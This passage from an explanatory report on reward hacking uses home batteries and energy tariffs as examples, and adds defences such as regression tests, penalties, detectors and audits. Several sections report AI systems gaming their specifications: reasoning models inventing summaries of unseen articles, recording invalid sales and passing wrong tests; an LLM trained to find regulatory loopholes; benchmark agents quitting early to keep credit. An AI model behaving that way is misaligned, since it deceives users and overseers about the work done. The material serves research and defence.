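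The definition is very strict. Suppose the reward leaves out battery wear, which costs €0.75 per full cycle, and one full cycle a day could earn €2.50 on Monday and €1.30 on each of Tuesday and Wednesday. Trading only on Monday earns €2.50, or €1.75 after wear. Trading only on Tuesday and Wednesday earns €2.60, but just €1.10 after wear. The reward is therefore hackable, even though the best policy, with or without wear, is to trade on all three days, and an agent that learned the task well would do no harm.

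Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every imperfect reward is hackable under the definition when an agent can choose its actions at random. If the available policies include every small adjustment to the probabilities of the agent's actions, two reward functions are unhackable only when they rank all the policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't avoid the problem.

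The argument is easiest to follow for an agent that may choose a policy at random each morning and keep to it all day. In this example, an idle battery saves nothing, the best policy saves €1.00 on the bill and €0.80 in real costs, and a mediocre policy saves €0.50 on the bill but only €0.20 in real costs. If the agent follows the best policy with a probability of three eighths and otherwise stays idle, on average it saves less on the bill than the mediocre policy (€0.375 against €0.50) but more in real costs (€0.30 against €0.20). Whenever a policy's position between the worst and the best differs on the two scales, some mixture of the worst and best policies falls between those two positions and reverses the ranking.

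Nearly every electricity tariff is hackable by this standard, because a tax on each kWh is enough to change the ranking of some pair of policies. The label therefore can't distinguish a dangerous tariff from a tolerable one. Skalse and colleagues concede that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. Their definition also counts behaviour that serves the tariff's purpose but earns little reward, which an agent is unlikely to find while pursuing reward.

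A narrower definition comes from Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies* (2024). It starts from a reference policy, which stands for ordinary behaviour, and requires the reward to correlate with the true objective under that policy. Reward hacking occurs if the policy that is best for the reward does worse on the true objective than the reference did. In the notation of *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), with $\tilde r$ for the training reward and $r$ for the true one, the condition is

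$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This definition fits the energy cases better. If the reference battery stores spare solar power and saves 40 cents a day in real costs, the trading loop counts as hacking because it raises those costs by 60 cents a day. The three-day example doesn't count, since the best policy is the same with or without wear. But the result depends heavily on the reference. If the reference is poor, an agent that achieves a tenth of the possible saving would still not count as hacking.

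### The same test for a faulty simulator

A mistake in the simulated battery can also reverse the ranking of two policies, even when the bill is calculated correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adapts the definition to this case. It keeps the reward fixed and compares the transition models of the simulator and the real system, which are the rules that determine the next state after each action. The simulator is exploitable if some policy beats another in simulation but loses to it in reality.

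A simulator might give a battery a round-trip efficiency of 1 when the real figure is 0.9, much like the discharge error in early versions of CityLearn. In simulation, buying a kWh at 20 cents and selling it at 21 earns one cent. The real battery returns only 0.9 kWh, which sells for 18.9 cents, so the same trade loses 1.1 cents and staying idle would be better.

The paper proves that any such reversal can be rewritten as a hackable pair of reward functions in one environment, but some hackable rewards do not correspond to any simulator error. This supports treating flawed rewards and missing constraints as one phenomenon, even though they are repaired differently. The paper also finds that simulators are harder to make safe. When an agent chooses from a finite list of policies, an imperfect but unhackable reward nearly always exists, but there is no such guarantee for simulators. The paper's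 version of the reward result adds a condition, missing from the 2022 theorem, that rules out a degenerate case.

What the paper offers instead is a limit on how far ahead an agent can safely plan. Scale the reward so that each hour earns between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the simulated and the real probabilities of the next state, from 0 for a perfect simulator to 1 for one that is always wrong somewhere. Let $\varepsilon$ be the size of reversal that the designer can tolerate. No larger reversal is possible as long as the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$ for a discount factor $\gamma$, stays at or below

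$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and a tolerance of one hour's maximum reward, $H$ is 11 hours, so a discount factor of 0.9, which gives a horizon of 10 hours, is safe. But an agent with that discount factor turns down a good trade when the sale is ten hours away, as the earlier example of a \$40 purchase and a \$60 sale showed. Raising the factor to 0.99 makes such trades attractive, but it also makes the largest possible reversal roughly a hundred times as large. Useful arbitrage and exploits that take hours to pay off both need an agent that looks far ahead.

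The bound suits rare faults better than small, steady ones. If a simulated battery stores 4.6 kWh where the real one stores 4.5, it reaches the wrong state every time it charges that way. $\delta$ is then 1, and the safe horizon shrinks to two hours even if the error is harmless. The proofs also cover only systems with finitely many states, but a battery's charge varies continuously.

### Goodhart's law and four ways to break a measure

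Goodhart's law is the informal version of all this. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a pattern in statistics tends to break down once people use it to control something, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019). The familiar version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the rewording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

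David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them. Each mechanism fits an energy loophole.

Regressional Goodhart arises because a measure contains error, and choosing the highest values also tends to select large errors. A company that calls on the households with the largest measured reductions in demand will pick many whose baselines are too high. Suppose real cuts and baseline errors are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. A household whose measured cut is 2 kWh above average will, on average, have made a real cut only 1 kWh above average. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form to beat, because a statistician who knows the size of the errors can correct for them.

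Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leaves the range in which the measure was reliable. The trading loop is an example, because a low bill indicates low supply costs for ordinary homes but not for a battery that trades all day. This form is harder to anticipate because the change can be abrupt. A house can export more and more solar power without trouble, and the loop becomes profitable only when the export price passes 16.7 cents.

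In causal Goodhart, the measure is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. Grids with a high load factor, the ratio of average to peak demand, tend to be under less strain because their peaks are low. Wasting electricity outside peak hours also raises the load factor by increasing average demand, but the cables still carry the same peak load.

Adversarial Goodhart requires someone who manipulates the measure, as the paper mills in Maine did when they ran their generators less during the days that set their baselines. It is less clear whether a trained agent fits this category. An agent that learns increase-decrease gaming also produces the overload it is later paid to remove, but it may have no representation of the grid operator or of any rule it is defeating.

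The damage a measure does also depends on how far it can diverge from its goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study this gap as optimisation of the measure continues. They call the law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful, and prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, meaning how likely very large gaps are. A fixed tax of 12 cents per kWh produces only moderate gaps, but an operator who must buy reactive power at almost any price can produce very large ones in a few intervals. The theorem doesn't cover tariffs directly, but it suggests that designers should most closely examine rare situations with very large payments.

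### Does stronger optimisation make gaming worse?

By 2022, researchers had good reason to expect reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment by Pan and others, who built deliberately flawed rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In some earlier experiments, the training reward and the true reward rose together at first, but then the true reward collapsed while the training reward kept rising. A designer who checked the agent only in the early phase would have approved it.

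*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) concludes that rewards will become harder to specify as policies grow more capable. In one of its hypothetical examples, an agent rewarded for making money on the stock market might earn the most through illegal market manipulation. The paper also argues that penalising misbehaviour can teach an agent to misbehave more subtly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models, warns against extrapolating its results, because the models it tested were too weak to manipulate their reward deliberately and the regularities it found might not hold for models that could.

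Evidence from energy is mixed on whether better optimisation increases gaming. Training in stages increased it by letting agents find profitable market strategies that ordinary training missed. In the battery markets of Abada and colleagues, stronger training removed the apparent collusion because it corrected the agents' mistakes, but it won't remove an exploit that earns the highest reward.

The most direct recent evidence comes from reasoning models, language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, one of several task files was empty and the grading program checked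 only the format of the answers, so a model could pass by inventing a summary of an article it had never seen. A customer-service model could send its rating link only to friendly customers. In two settings, the model had to write code that passed a set of tests, one of which was wrong.

Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the ranking is out of date.

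The more lasting result comes from four pairs of openly available models, each pair consisting of a model before and after reinforcement learning. In every pair, the later model gamed its task more often, by 32 to 170 per cent in relative terms. An increase of 170 per cent would turn a rate of 10 per cent into 27 per cent. Across the models, the average increase was 43 per cent in non-coding settings and 301 per cent in coding settings, which resembled the tasks used in training.

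Part of the rise may reflect skill rather than inclination, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress in the complicated settings to have a chance to cheat. Increasing reasoning effort had a smaller effect. All six models in that comparison gamed more with high than with low reasoning effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning at all.

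Instructions reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. Telling models to skip a task they couldn't do cut invented summaries to below 3 per cent for every model except Grok 4, which still produced them 7 per cent of the time. Telling models not to use the exploit nearly ended the invalid sales but had less effect on the coding tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that a real user seldom knows the exploit well enough to forbid it.

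### Learning to find loopholes in 72 sets of rules

A second study of language models comes closer to tariffs because it replaces the reward function with regulations. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. The researchers reconstructed 32 of these from real regulations, leaving out the fixes that authorities later made to close loopholes. They planted loopholes in another 20, and moved those same loopholes into invented worlds for the last 20.

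None of the rule systems they describe is an electricity tariff or market. The closest is an "arcane energy network", one of the fictional settings they suggested for the invented worlds. The real regulations cover things like airline tickets, drug patents and share sales by company insiders.

In each system a language model, Qwen3-30B, reads the rules and a list of what earns or loses points. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes. It writes six plans in prose in each of ten rounds, and a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates each plan into actions, works out the consequences and awards a score. Plans that break a rule added during the run earn nothing. The others earn more if they beat the best earlier score and if they rank high among the six. Whenever a plan succeeds through a loophole, the program adds a new rule against it to the next prompt.

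Liu and colleagues then counted how many of the removed historical fixes matched a loophole the model had found, and how many of the model's plans matched at least one fix. The alternatives in the table used the same number of plans.

| Method | Historical fixes recovered | Plans that matched a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% |
| All plans in one pass, no feedback | 53.75% | 84.34% |
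| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Repeated prompting with the new rules | 42.81% | 79.32% |

Reinforcement learning did best, but its lead is smaller than a comparison with repeated prompting suggests. The untrained model recovered more than half of the fixes in a single pass, so most of the result came from what it could already do. Its training data may also have described some of these loopholes. One airline plan recommends buying a longer trip and leaving at the stopover, and uses the common name for this, "hidden city" ticketing. In the invented worlds, where such prior knowledge helps less, reinforcement learning recovered 52.1 per cent of the planted loopholes, while the untrained model recovered 60.6 per cent in a single pass. Four other open models trained the same way recovered between 46 and 52 per cent of the historical fixes.

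Heavier penalties had little effect. Liu and colleagues multiplied the points lost for bad outcomes by factors from 0 to 20. The higher factors delayed the first successful loophole, but the model still recovered most of the historical fixes. One would expect this if a good loophole avoids the events that trigger a penalty, since the size of the penalty then makes no difference. Changes to the training method also had limited effect. In three of the rule systems, the most effective change, which made the model's writing less varied, cut average recovery from 70 to 57 per cent.

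Patching gave more mixed results. The researchers continued training for 100 rounds in five systems. In the drug-patent system, the model found 64 different loopholes while the program added 58 rules. Scores peaked early in four of the five systems, but later plans often kept the old mechanism and were reworded to fit the new rule. Liu and colleagues conclude that many patches addressed the visible features of a plan but not its mechanism. Queensland's ban on battery exports would have had the same weakness without the added limit on daytime use. Yet in four of the five systems, no plan passed in the final round. The patches may have worked better than the conclusion implies, unless those plans failed only because they didn't beat an earlier score.

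All these figures depend on Gemini, which simulated the consequences, wrote the new rules and matched plans to fixes. Human reviewers agreed with its matches in 93 of 100 cases, though two reviewers working independently agreed with each other in only 83. Human reviewers accepted its translation of plans into actions 89.8 per cent of the time. Some errors inflated the results. In one, Gemini classified a plan to remove pre-ticked consent boxes as a loophole, although the later rule required their removal. A broad plan can also match many fixes, and the airline plan alone received credit for nine out of ten.

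The researchers also checked whether the model had learned what the simulator scores highly instead of how to find loopholes in the rules. When asked which of two plans would score higher, it was right 53.7 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because training can shape a model's plans without making it able to predict their scores. The study is good evidence that reward can steer a model towards known kinds of loophole, but it provides little evidence of how much money such plans would make outside the simulation.

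### Bugs, obedient agents and bad regulation

An efficiency entered the wrong way round is a programming bug, and many such faults in the CityLearn record need no special concept. The battery that stayed worn after a reset, for example, harmed the agents trained on it, but no agent exploited it. Ngo and colleagues do count exploited bugs as reward hacking, which is useful because training can lead an agent to exploit a rare error regularly if doing so increases its reward. Suppose a fault multiplies the electricity price by ten in the first hour of every month. A controller that follows a fixed timetable will seldom profit from it, but an agent that observes the date can learn to reach that hour with a full battery every time. The trading loop doesn't need a bug, since the battery and the bill can both work as written.

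Another objection is that the agent did what it was told. Dharna and colleagues would largely agree, since they describe machine learning as often delivering what people asked for but not what they wanted. An agent can still game a reward while following it, because gaming requires only a gap between the reward and its purpose. But the objection does expose a weakness in the formal definitions above, which all need a second function for the true objective that somebody has to supply. For an owner who wants only profit, that function is the same as the reward. Anyone who accuses an agent of gaming should therefore name whose purpose it failed to serve, preferably a purpose that person stated before the agent was trained.

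Instructions are a weaker defence for the reasoning models, some of which kept using an exploit after being explicitly told not to. A battery agent has no equivalent instruction unless its designer builds one into the reward or the permitted actions.

Tariff loopholes can also be seen as a fault of regulation. Householders in Queensland and traders at J.P. Morgan found theirs without any learning algorithm, and closing the gaps in the rules would have stopped both people and agents. SocioHack partly supports this view, since a model with no further training recovered most of what the trained one did. Learning mainly reduces the expertise needed to find a loophole. A paper mill needs someone who understands baseline rules and is willing to bend them, whereas an agent can arrive at a similar strategy from prices and profits alone, and its owner may not know. Regulators can still hold the owner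 responsible, but intent is harder to infer from an agent's bids than from a trader's emails.

### How far a tariff resembles a reward function

Liu and colleagues base their study on the idea that regulations are built like reward functions, with measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions that only partly express the intent. Tariffs closely resemble reward functions because both attach numbers to behaviour and can be checked for loops with the same inequality. When a designer uses the household bill as the reward, the tariff and the reward function are the same formula, so every flaw in the tariff carries over into training.

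Reward functions and tariffs are less alike in their purposes. The designer of a home battery can decide that lower emissions matter most and judge the agent by that. A tariff has to pay for the network, raise taxes, support solar power and shift demand away from the evening, and the people affected disagree about how to rank these aims. There may therefore be no single function $J_2$ for judging whether the tariff is hackable. The 12 cents of tax in a 30-cent price distorts the signal about fuel costs, but the treasury includes it deliberately to raise revenue.

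Tariffs also depend on customers not exploiting them fully. Most households don't recalculate their bills every hour, and many would think it absurd to make twelve trades a day, even at a profit. A tariff with a loophole can therefore work for years. Training removes this protection because it keeps adjusting the agent's behaviour towards whatever earns more. The designer can compensate by restricting the agent's actions or stopping its training early, while a regulator has little control over how hard customers optimise.

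Enforcement also differs between real markets and simulators. J.P. Morgan's trading arm had to return money and pay a penalty years after its first bids. People who know a regulator can do this may leave a profitable loophole alone. In a simulator that contains only the tariff, the agent keeps every euro it collects. The designer could subtract an expected fine from the reward, but that requires estimating how likely the regulator is to object to a strategy nobody has seen yet.

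## Finding and closing loopholes before an agent is used

A designer can find many loopholes in a simulator before the agent controls a real battery. For the home battery from the earlier sections, a sensible sequence of tests starts with the cheapest:

1. Check that the simulated battery never creates energy.
2. Search the tariff for trades that pay the owner but raise the cost of supply.
3. Run short programs written to exploit known loopholes.
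4. Compare the trained agent with the best schedule under perfect foresight.
5. Record wasted energy, peak load and battery cycles separately from the reward.

Only the last two need a trained agent.

### Checking the energy and the prices

The home battery loses 10 per cent of the energy sent to it. Whatever the agent does, the meters must therefore agree with the state of charge over any run of $T$ hours:

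$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (n_t + S_t - L_t) = (E_T - E_0) + 0.1\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t.$$

The energy that the grid and the solar panels supply beyond the household's demand should equal the increase in stored energy plus the charging loss. If a faulty battery returned 10 kWh for every 10 kWh sent to it, the excess supply would be zero, but the increase in stored energy plus the loss would be 1 kWh. The designer should test random actions, including requests beyond the battery's limits, because a sensible schedule may never trigger the fault.

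The energy balance should also be summed across episode resets. If every one-day episode starts with a full 10 kWh battery and the agent empties it each evening, each reset adds 10 kWh without it being bought or generated, but the energy still balances within each day.

In 2022, CityLearn's simulated battery stayed worn after a reset. An energy-balance test misses this fault because the energy still adds up. To catch it, the designer can replay the same actions on the same data in a fresh simulator and in one that has already run a hundred episodes. The results should be identical. Charging and discharging at the same time also conserves energy, so it needs a separate check.

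None of this reveals a flaw in the tariff. For that, a program can try every pair of hours, buying in hour $t$ and selling in hour $s$, and flag each pair for which

$$\eta\,p_s - p_t > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \eta\,v_s - v_t < 0,$$

where $p$ is the price at the meter and $v$ the real cost of supply. The program flags the earlier trading loop for every pair of hours. The night purchase raises no flag if evening electricity really is expensive enough to supply. In hours when the house has spare solar power, $p_s$ must be the export price even if the battery is running the fridge. Otherwise the search misses the Queensland trick of using the battery at home to free solar power for sale.

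The search looks at only two hours at a time, so it misses payments that depend on a longer history. For example, wasting 1 kWh to inflate a demand-response baseline looks like a loss of 20 cents because the rebate comes days later. The search also misses payments for cancelling a declared plan and any effect of the owner's trades on the price.

### Running a scripted exploiter

A designer who already suspects such a loophole can write a program that uses it. One program might empty the battery just before the episode ends, and another might waste energy on the days that set a baseline. The designer then compares their scores with those of programs that work as intended, such as one that charges at night. In one-day episodes that start with a full battery, selling the opening charge earns €3.00 and trading as intended earns €1.89, so the simulator fails the test.

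Osei ran a comparison like this before training the cleaning robot and found that the sensor's reward barely distinguished hiding dirt from removing it. On 20 random layouts, a program that covered dirt with rugs averaged 24.0 on this reward, and a program that took dirt to the bin averaged 23.9. The second program binned an average of 3.6 of the four pieces of dirt, while the first binned none.

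The most thorough published example is *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026), in which language models run an online clothes shop for 30 to 365 simulated days. The score is weighted 70 per cent on business growth, 20 per cent on reliable service and 10 per cent on attendance, the share of working periods in which the agent was present. The researchers audited 756 early trials and searched the code for exploits. They closed each loophole they found and wrote a regression test for it, which runs after every change to the software and fails if the loophole has reopened. The table shows four of the seven exploits.

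| Exploit | Evidence from the audit | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Quit early and keep full attendance credit | Leaving after 5 of 60 periods scored 100%; 16 trials left early | Count all the periods in the task |
| End the run to cancel open orders without fines | 478 trials shed at least five obligations | Enforce everything that came due |
| Relist a withdrawn product without paying the fee | 201 free listings in 38 trials | Charge the fee however the product is listed |
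| Refund only 80% of the price | Earned full credit for the return | Give credit in proportion to the refund |

Most of the figures that Raghuvanshi and colleagues call measured payoffs are counts of how often something happened. Quitting after 5 of 60 periods gained only about 0.09 on a total score that runs from 0 to 1, because attendance has a small weight. The number of cancelled orders does not show that agents ended their runs in order to cancel them, since a busy shop usually has open orders when a run stops.

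They also combined the exploits in one scripted policy, which they rerun whenever they recalibrate the scores. After the repairs, it averaged 0.039, while three honest trading policies averaged between 0.463 and 0.764. They require the scripted policy to score below every honest policy, though this can't include the policy that does nothing, since that scored zero.

An exploit can still raise an agent's score even if it earns little on its own. In a year-long battery episode, a program that only sells the opening charge earns €3.00, while honest trading earns €690. The simulator would pass a test that compares these totals, but an agent could trade honestly all year and still earn up to €3.00 more by emptying the battery at the end. A stricter test adds each exploit to an honest program and checks whether the score rises.

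The researchers also tried 300 episodes of random search and 300 of hill climbing, which keeps small changes that raise the score. The best scores were 0.21 for random search and 0.40 for hill climbing, against a pass mark of 0.72. They take this as a sign that searches using little compute can't game the score, but neither search found competent honest play either, so this was a weak test.

### Regression tests for a tariff

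A supplier could keep a similar collection of tests for a tariff and run it before every price change. The test for the Queensland loophole would simulate a house that charges its battery at night, runs on it by day and exports its solar power. The tariff would fail if the house earned more than it would without the battery. Banning only battery exports would not be enough to pass, because the house exports solar power. Testing the profit avoids the weakness of many SocioHack patches, which missed the mechanism of a plan.

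The tests should also include honest customers. Two of the nine faults in the StoreBench catalogue harmed agents that behaved well. In one, a rounding error of less than a cent made the payment system reject full refunds but accept smaller ones. Similarly, a tariff that pays nothing for battery exports blocks the trading loop but also removes the reward for helping the grid on evenings when electricity is expensive.

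Loopholes are harder to fix in a tariff than in StoreBench, whose developers could change their shop's rules whenever they found a fault. The designer of a home-battery agent usually has to accept the supplier's tariff, and some Queensland customers keep their premium rate until 2028. The designer can still restrict the agent's actions or add a penalty to its reward.

### Telling a bad reward from an undertrained agent

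A trained agent can make mistakes because it has not learned to maximize its reward or because the reward favors the wrong behavior. Suppose an agent can sell the energy in a full battery for €0.15 per kWh at noon or €0.30 at seven in the evening, and it sells at noon. It has probably not learned to wait. But if a bonus raises the noon price to €0.35, selling at noon is the best choice under the reward, and more training will only make the agent do it more consistently.

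To tell these cases apart, the designer needs the best schedule. A home battery is simple enough to calculate it exactly for recorded prices and demand. The program divides the state of charge into small steps and works backwards from the last hour. If $V_t(E)$ is the most the battery can still earn from hour $t$ with charge $E$, then

$$V_t(E) = \max_a \left[r_t(E,a) + V_{t+1}(E')\right],$$

where $a$ is an action and $E'$ the charge it leaves. The designer then looks at both the agent's score and what the best schedule does.

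| | Best schedule serves the purpose | Best schedule defeats the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Agent scores close to the best | No fault found | The agent has learned to exploit a bad reward |
| Agent scores far below the best | The agent needs better training | The reward is bad, and better training may make the agent worse |

Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, a browser tool for teaching reinforcement learning, gives a very clear example. An agent crosses a grid of 25 squares to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each earlier step costs 0.1 points. Falling into a pit ends the episode and normally costs 10 points, but students can change that number. The goal is eight steps from the start and the nearest pit is four. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$ and a pit reward of $R$, the two routes are worth

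$$V_{\text{goal}} = -0.1\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^6) + 10\,\gamma^7 \approx 6.38,$$

$$V_{\text{pit}} = -0.1\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2) + R\,\gamma^3 \approx -0.285 + 0.857\,R.$$

The pit becomes the better choice when its reward $R$ exceeds 7.774. Jueng tried pit rewards of +5 and +20, and with both, the agent learned to enter a pit in all ten training runs. At +20, the pit is worth about 16.9, so the agent had correctly learned a bad reward. At +5, the pit is worth only about 4.0, so the agent was passing up the more valuable goal. The pit was closer and ended the episode, which left the agent few chances to discover the goal. Jueng admits first mistaking the +5 case for reward hacking.

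The reward still contributed to the failure at +5, since the same kind of agent learns to reach the goal under the normal penalty for pits. A designer could fix the +5 case by improving exploration or by restoring the penalty, but better exploration would not help at +20.

The answer also depends on the discount factor. With a pit reward of +9, the pit is better at $\gamma = 0.95$, but the goal is better without discounting. A designer should therefore calculate the best schedule both with the agent's discount factor and without discounting. If the two schedules differ, the agent may be correctly optimizing an objective that undervalues later income.

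A levelled-off training curve can't replace comparing the agent's profit with the maximum possible, as the generator study by Xu and colleagues showed. The competitor's bids had only ten price levels, so the researchers could calculate the maximum profit by trying each possible market price. They tested four ways of turning the agent's output into valid bids. Three earned money quickly at first and then stalled. The fourth lost more while exploring but came within 10 per cent of the maximum after 328 episodes, which the others had not done after 1,000. A designer who stopped training early would probably have chosen one of the three that stalled.

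A benchmark with perfect foresight sets an unfairly high standard, because a real agent doesn't know when the oven will be on. Part of the gap between the agent and the benchmark therefore comes from missing information. The designer can estimate that part by training a second agent that also observes future prices and demand. If the second agent closes the gap, the original agent fell short more because of missing information than because of insufficient training.

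An agent that earns more than the calculated maximum has usually found a simulator error. Suppose the designer calculates, using the correct efficiency of 0.9, that trading a full battery between €0.10 and €0.30 earns at most €1.89 a day. In a faulty simulator with no losses, the agent can earn €2.00. The designer would miss this error by calculating the maximum in the same simulator, because the error would raise the maximum to €2.00 as well. In markets where the agent moves prices or rivals respond, there may be no single best schedule to calculate.

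### Logging what the reward leaves out

The designer also has to judge whether the best schedule serves its purpose, and can't tell that from the reward alone. A separate log of physical results gives some evidence. In the home battery, one full cycle a day wastes 1.1 kWh, while the trading loop completes 5.4 cycles and wastes 6 kWh a day, so the loop stands out in the log even though its bill looks excellent. A log of battery cycles would also have exposed an agent that trades on tiny price differences because its reward doesn't include battery wear.

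The log should be compared with one from a program that doesn't exploit loopholes, since useful arbitrage also wastes some energy and wears the battery. Judging peak load requires information from outside the house. Charging at night raises the house's demand to 5.5 kW, which may be harmless if the neighbours are asleep but harmful if their batteries are charging too.

Measuring wasted energy, peak demand and battery use would not detect increase-decrease gaming, because a cancelled purchase affects none of them. Detecting it requires comparing a record of the grid operator's payments with what the company would have consumed anyway.

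Keeping some measurements out of the reward permanently is also useful. Once the designer rewards a good load factor, for example, that load factor is no longer independent evidence that the grid is under less strain.

### Charging the agent for known exploits

When the designer can't repair the tariff or simulator, a penalty can remove the gain from an exploit. Osei tested this on the cleaning robot with a penalty of one unit each time it covered dirt with a rug, and another unit if it ended the episode still carrying dirt. The training reward subtracted twice this penalty. The table compares the final runs of the original and the modified agent.

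| | Sensor reward only | Cost added |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor score | 23 | 23 |
| Pieces of dirt covered | 2 | 0 |
| Pieces delivered to the bin, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Total cost | 2 | 1 |

The agent stopped hiding dirt but cleaned only half the room. Osei writes that it had also stopped abandoning dirt, but the remaining cost of 1 means it finished with a piece undelivered.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the cost, because the modified agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. The demonstrations were probably essential, because in an earlier version new experience gradually overwrote them and the agent's real performance fell back towards the original agent's. Osei also trained and tested both agents on a single layout.

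Osei proves that in this small world the gap between the sensor's reward and the real one is exactly the cost:

$$\text{sensor reward} = \text{real reward} + \text{cost}.$$

Subtracting twice the cost from the sensor's reward leaves the real reward minus the cost. The agent never observed the real reward directly, but the designer had supplied it by listing every way to raise the sensor's score without cleaning. Designers can rarely list every way to exploit a tariff.

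A designer who knows about the trading loop might heavily penalise any sale less than two hours after a purchase. With an import price of €0.15 and an export price of €0.20, the agent can still buy for an hour, wait for two, sell for an hour and start again, earning €0.90 from six rounds a day. The penalty prevents quick resale but doesn't remove the price difference that makes the loop profitable.

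Osei also derives a guarantee that if the simulator blocks further exploits once the cost reaches $K$, the real reward can't fall more than $K$ below the sensor's reward. Osei didn't train an agent under such a limit, and the guarantee covers only exploits that the designer has counted. A connection limit imposed before the market closes also makes a harmful plan impossible instead of expensive.

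### Automated detection

A detector might find exploits that the designer hasn't listed. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) combined six detectors and tested them on games, simulated robots, grid worlds and three custom tasks. None of the tasks involved energy. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes and judged that 21.3 per cent contained reward hacking. The system found 81.7 per cent of those episodes, and 78.4 per cent of its alarms were correct.

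The detector found about 375 of 459 hacked episodes and raised about 103 false alarms, which is a useful result when a fifth of all episodes are hacked. If only 1 per cent were hacked and the error rates stayed the same, 10,000 episodes would produce about 82 correct alarms and 600 false ones, so only about one alarm in eight would be right.

A further reason for caution is that the two detectors that contributed most compare the training reward with the true objective, which somebody has to define and measure for every task. For a home battery this would mean knowing the real cost of supply, and a designer who knows that could often use it as the reward. Shihab and colleagues also chose their alarm thresholds on the same expert-labelled set they used to report accuracy. They used cross-validation and held out whole combinations of task and algorithm for testing, which reduces the risk of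 overstated accuracy. But they report accuracy for all 2,156 labelled episodes, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from episodes that were not used to set the thresholds.

The detectors themselves labelled 13,091 of the study's 15,247 episodes, by majority or near-majority agreement. The researchers acknowledge that this is circular and exclude those episodes from the accuracy figures. The total is also hard to reconcile with the timing of hacking, which reportedly emerged between episodes 200 and 800. Ten runs of each combination of 15 tasks and five algorithms make 750 runs, or only about 20 episodes per run. Both figures can be right only if the researchers kept a small sample from much longer runs.

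The accuracy figures therefore probably overstate how well a detector would work for an energy agent. It could still help choose which runs a person should inspect, particularly if the designer supplies physical measurements such as wasted energy.

### Learning agents as auditors

A market designer can train an agent to look for exploits. *ANALYSE* (Wolgast, Nieße and colleagues, 2023) describes open-source software for this purpose, which connects simulators of a power grid, a local market for reactive power and the communication network between them. An agent rewarded for profit searches for market exploits, while one rewarded for damage searches for ways to cause a blackout. Users can also train a defending agent against an attacker.

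Connecting the three simulators lets an agent find exploits that no single simulator contains. For example, it might block a competitor's messages and then sell at a higher price. The published example has only four connection points and two solar installations. It shows how to set up an audit but does not report a new exploit.

Wolgast and colleagues warn that an agent with too few possible actions can create "a false sense of security". Simplifying the market can also create one. In the 2021 reactive-power experiment, the weakness was in the program that the grid operator used to choose the cheapest purchases. That program is slow, so the ANALYSE market replaces it with a simpler rule for accepting cheap and useful offers, which means an audit of this market wouldn't test the program that failed.

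An audit can also miss a loophole because the agent was poorly trained. In the experiment by Zobernig and colleagues, training in a single stage was enough to reproduce a known exploit with two markets but not with four. The agent trained on all four at once settled on a compromise between them, although it received as much training as the one taught in stages. Finding a known exploit in a simple market therefore doesn't show that an audit would find one in a complicated market. A designer can test the audit by planting a loophole in the full market and seeing whether the agent finds it.

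Repeating the audit helps only if the agent has some chance of success. If an exploit exists and each independent run finds it with probability $q$, then the probability that $n$ runs all miss it is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

If each training run has a probability $q = 0.3$ of finding an exploit, ten independent runs will all miss it about 3 per cent of the time. But if the algorithm can't learn the exploit, $q$ is zero and even a thousand runs will miss it. In the 2021 experiment, one algorithm found the exploit in all 15 runs, while another, trained by the same procedure, never found it. An auditor trained on one-day episodes also can't learn to inflate a ten-day baseline, however often the designer repeats the training.

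When the agents used in an audit find a loophole, the designer can replay their actions, check the profit and turn the exploit into a regression test. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, so the auditor should publish what the agents could observe and do, how long their episodes lasted, which algorithms trained them and which planted loopholes they found.
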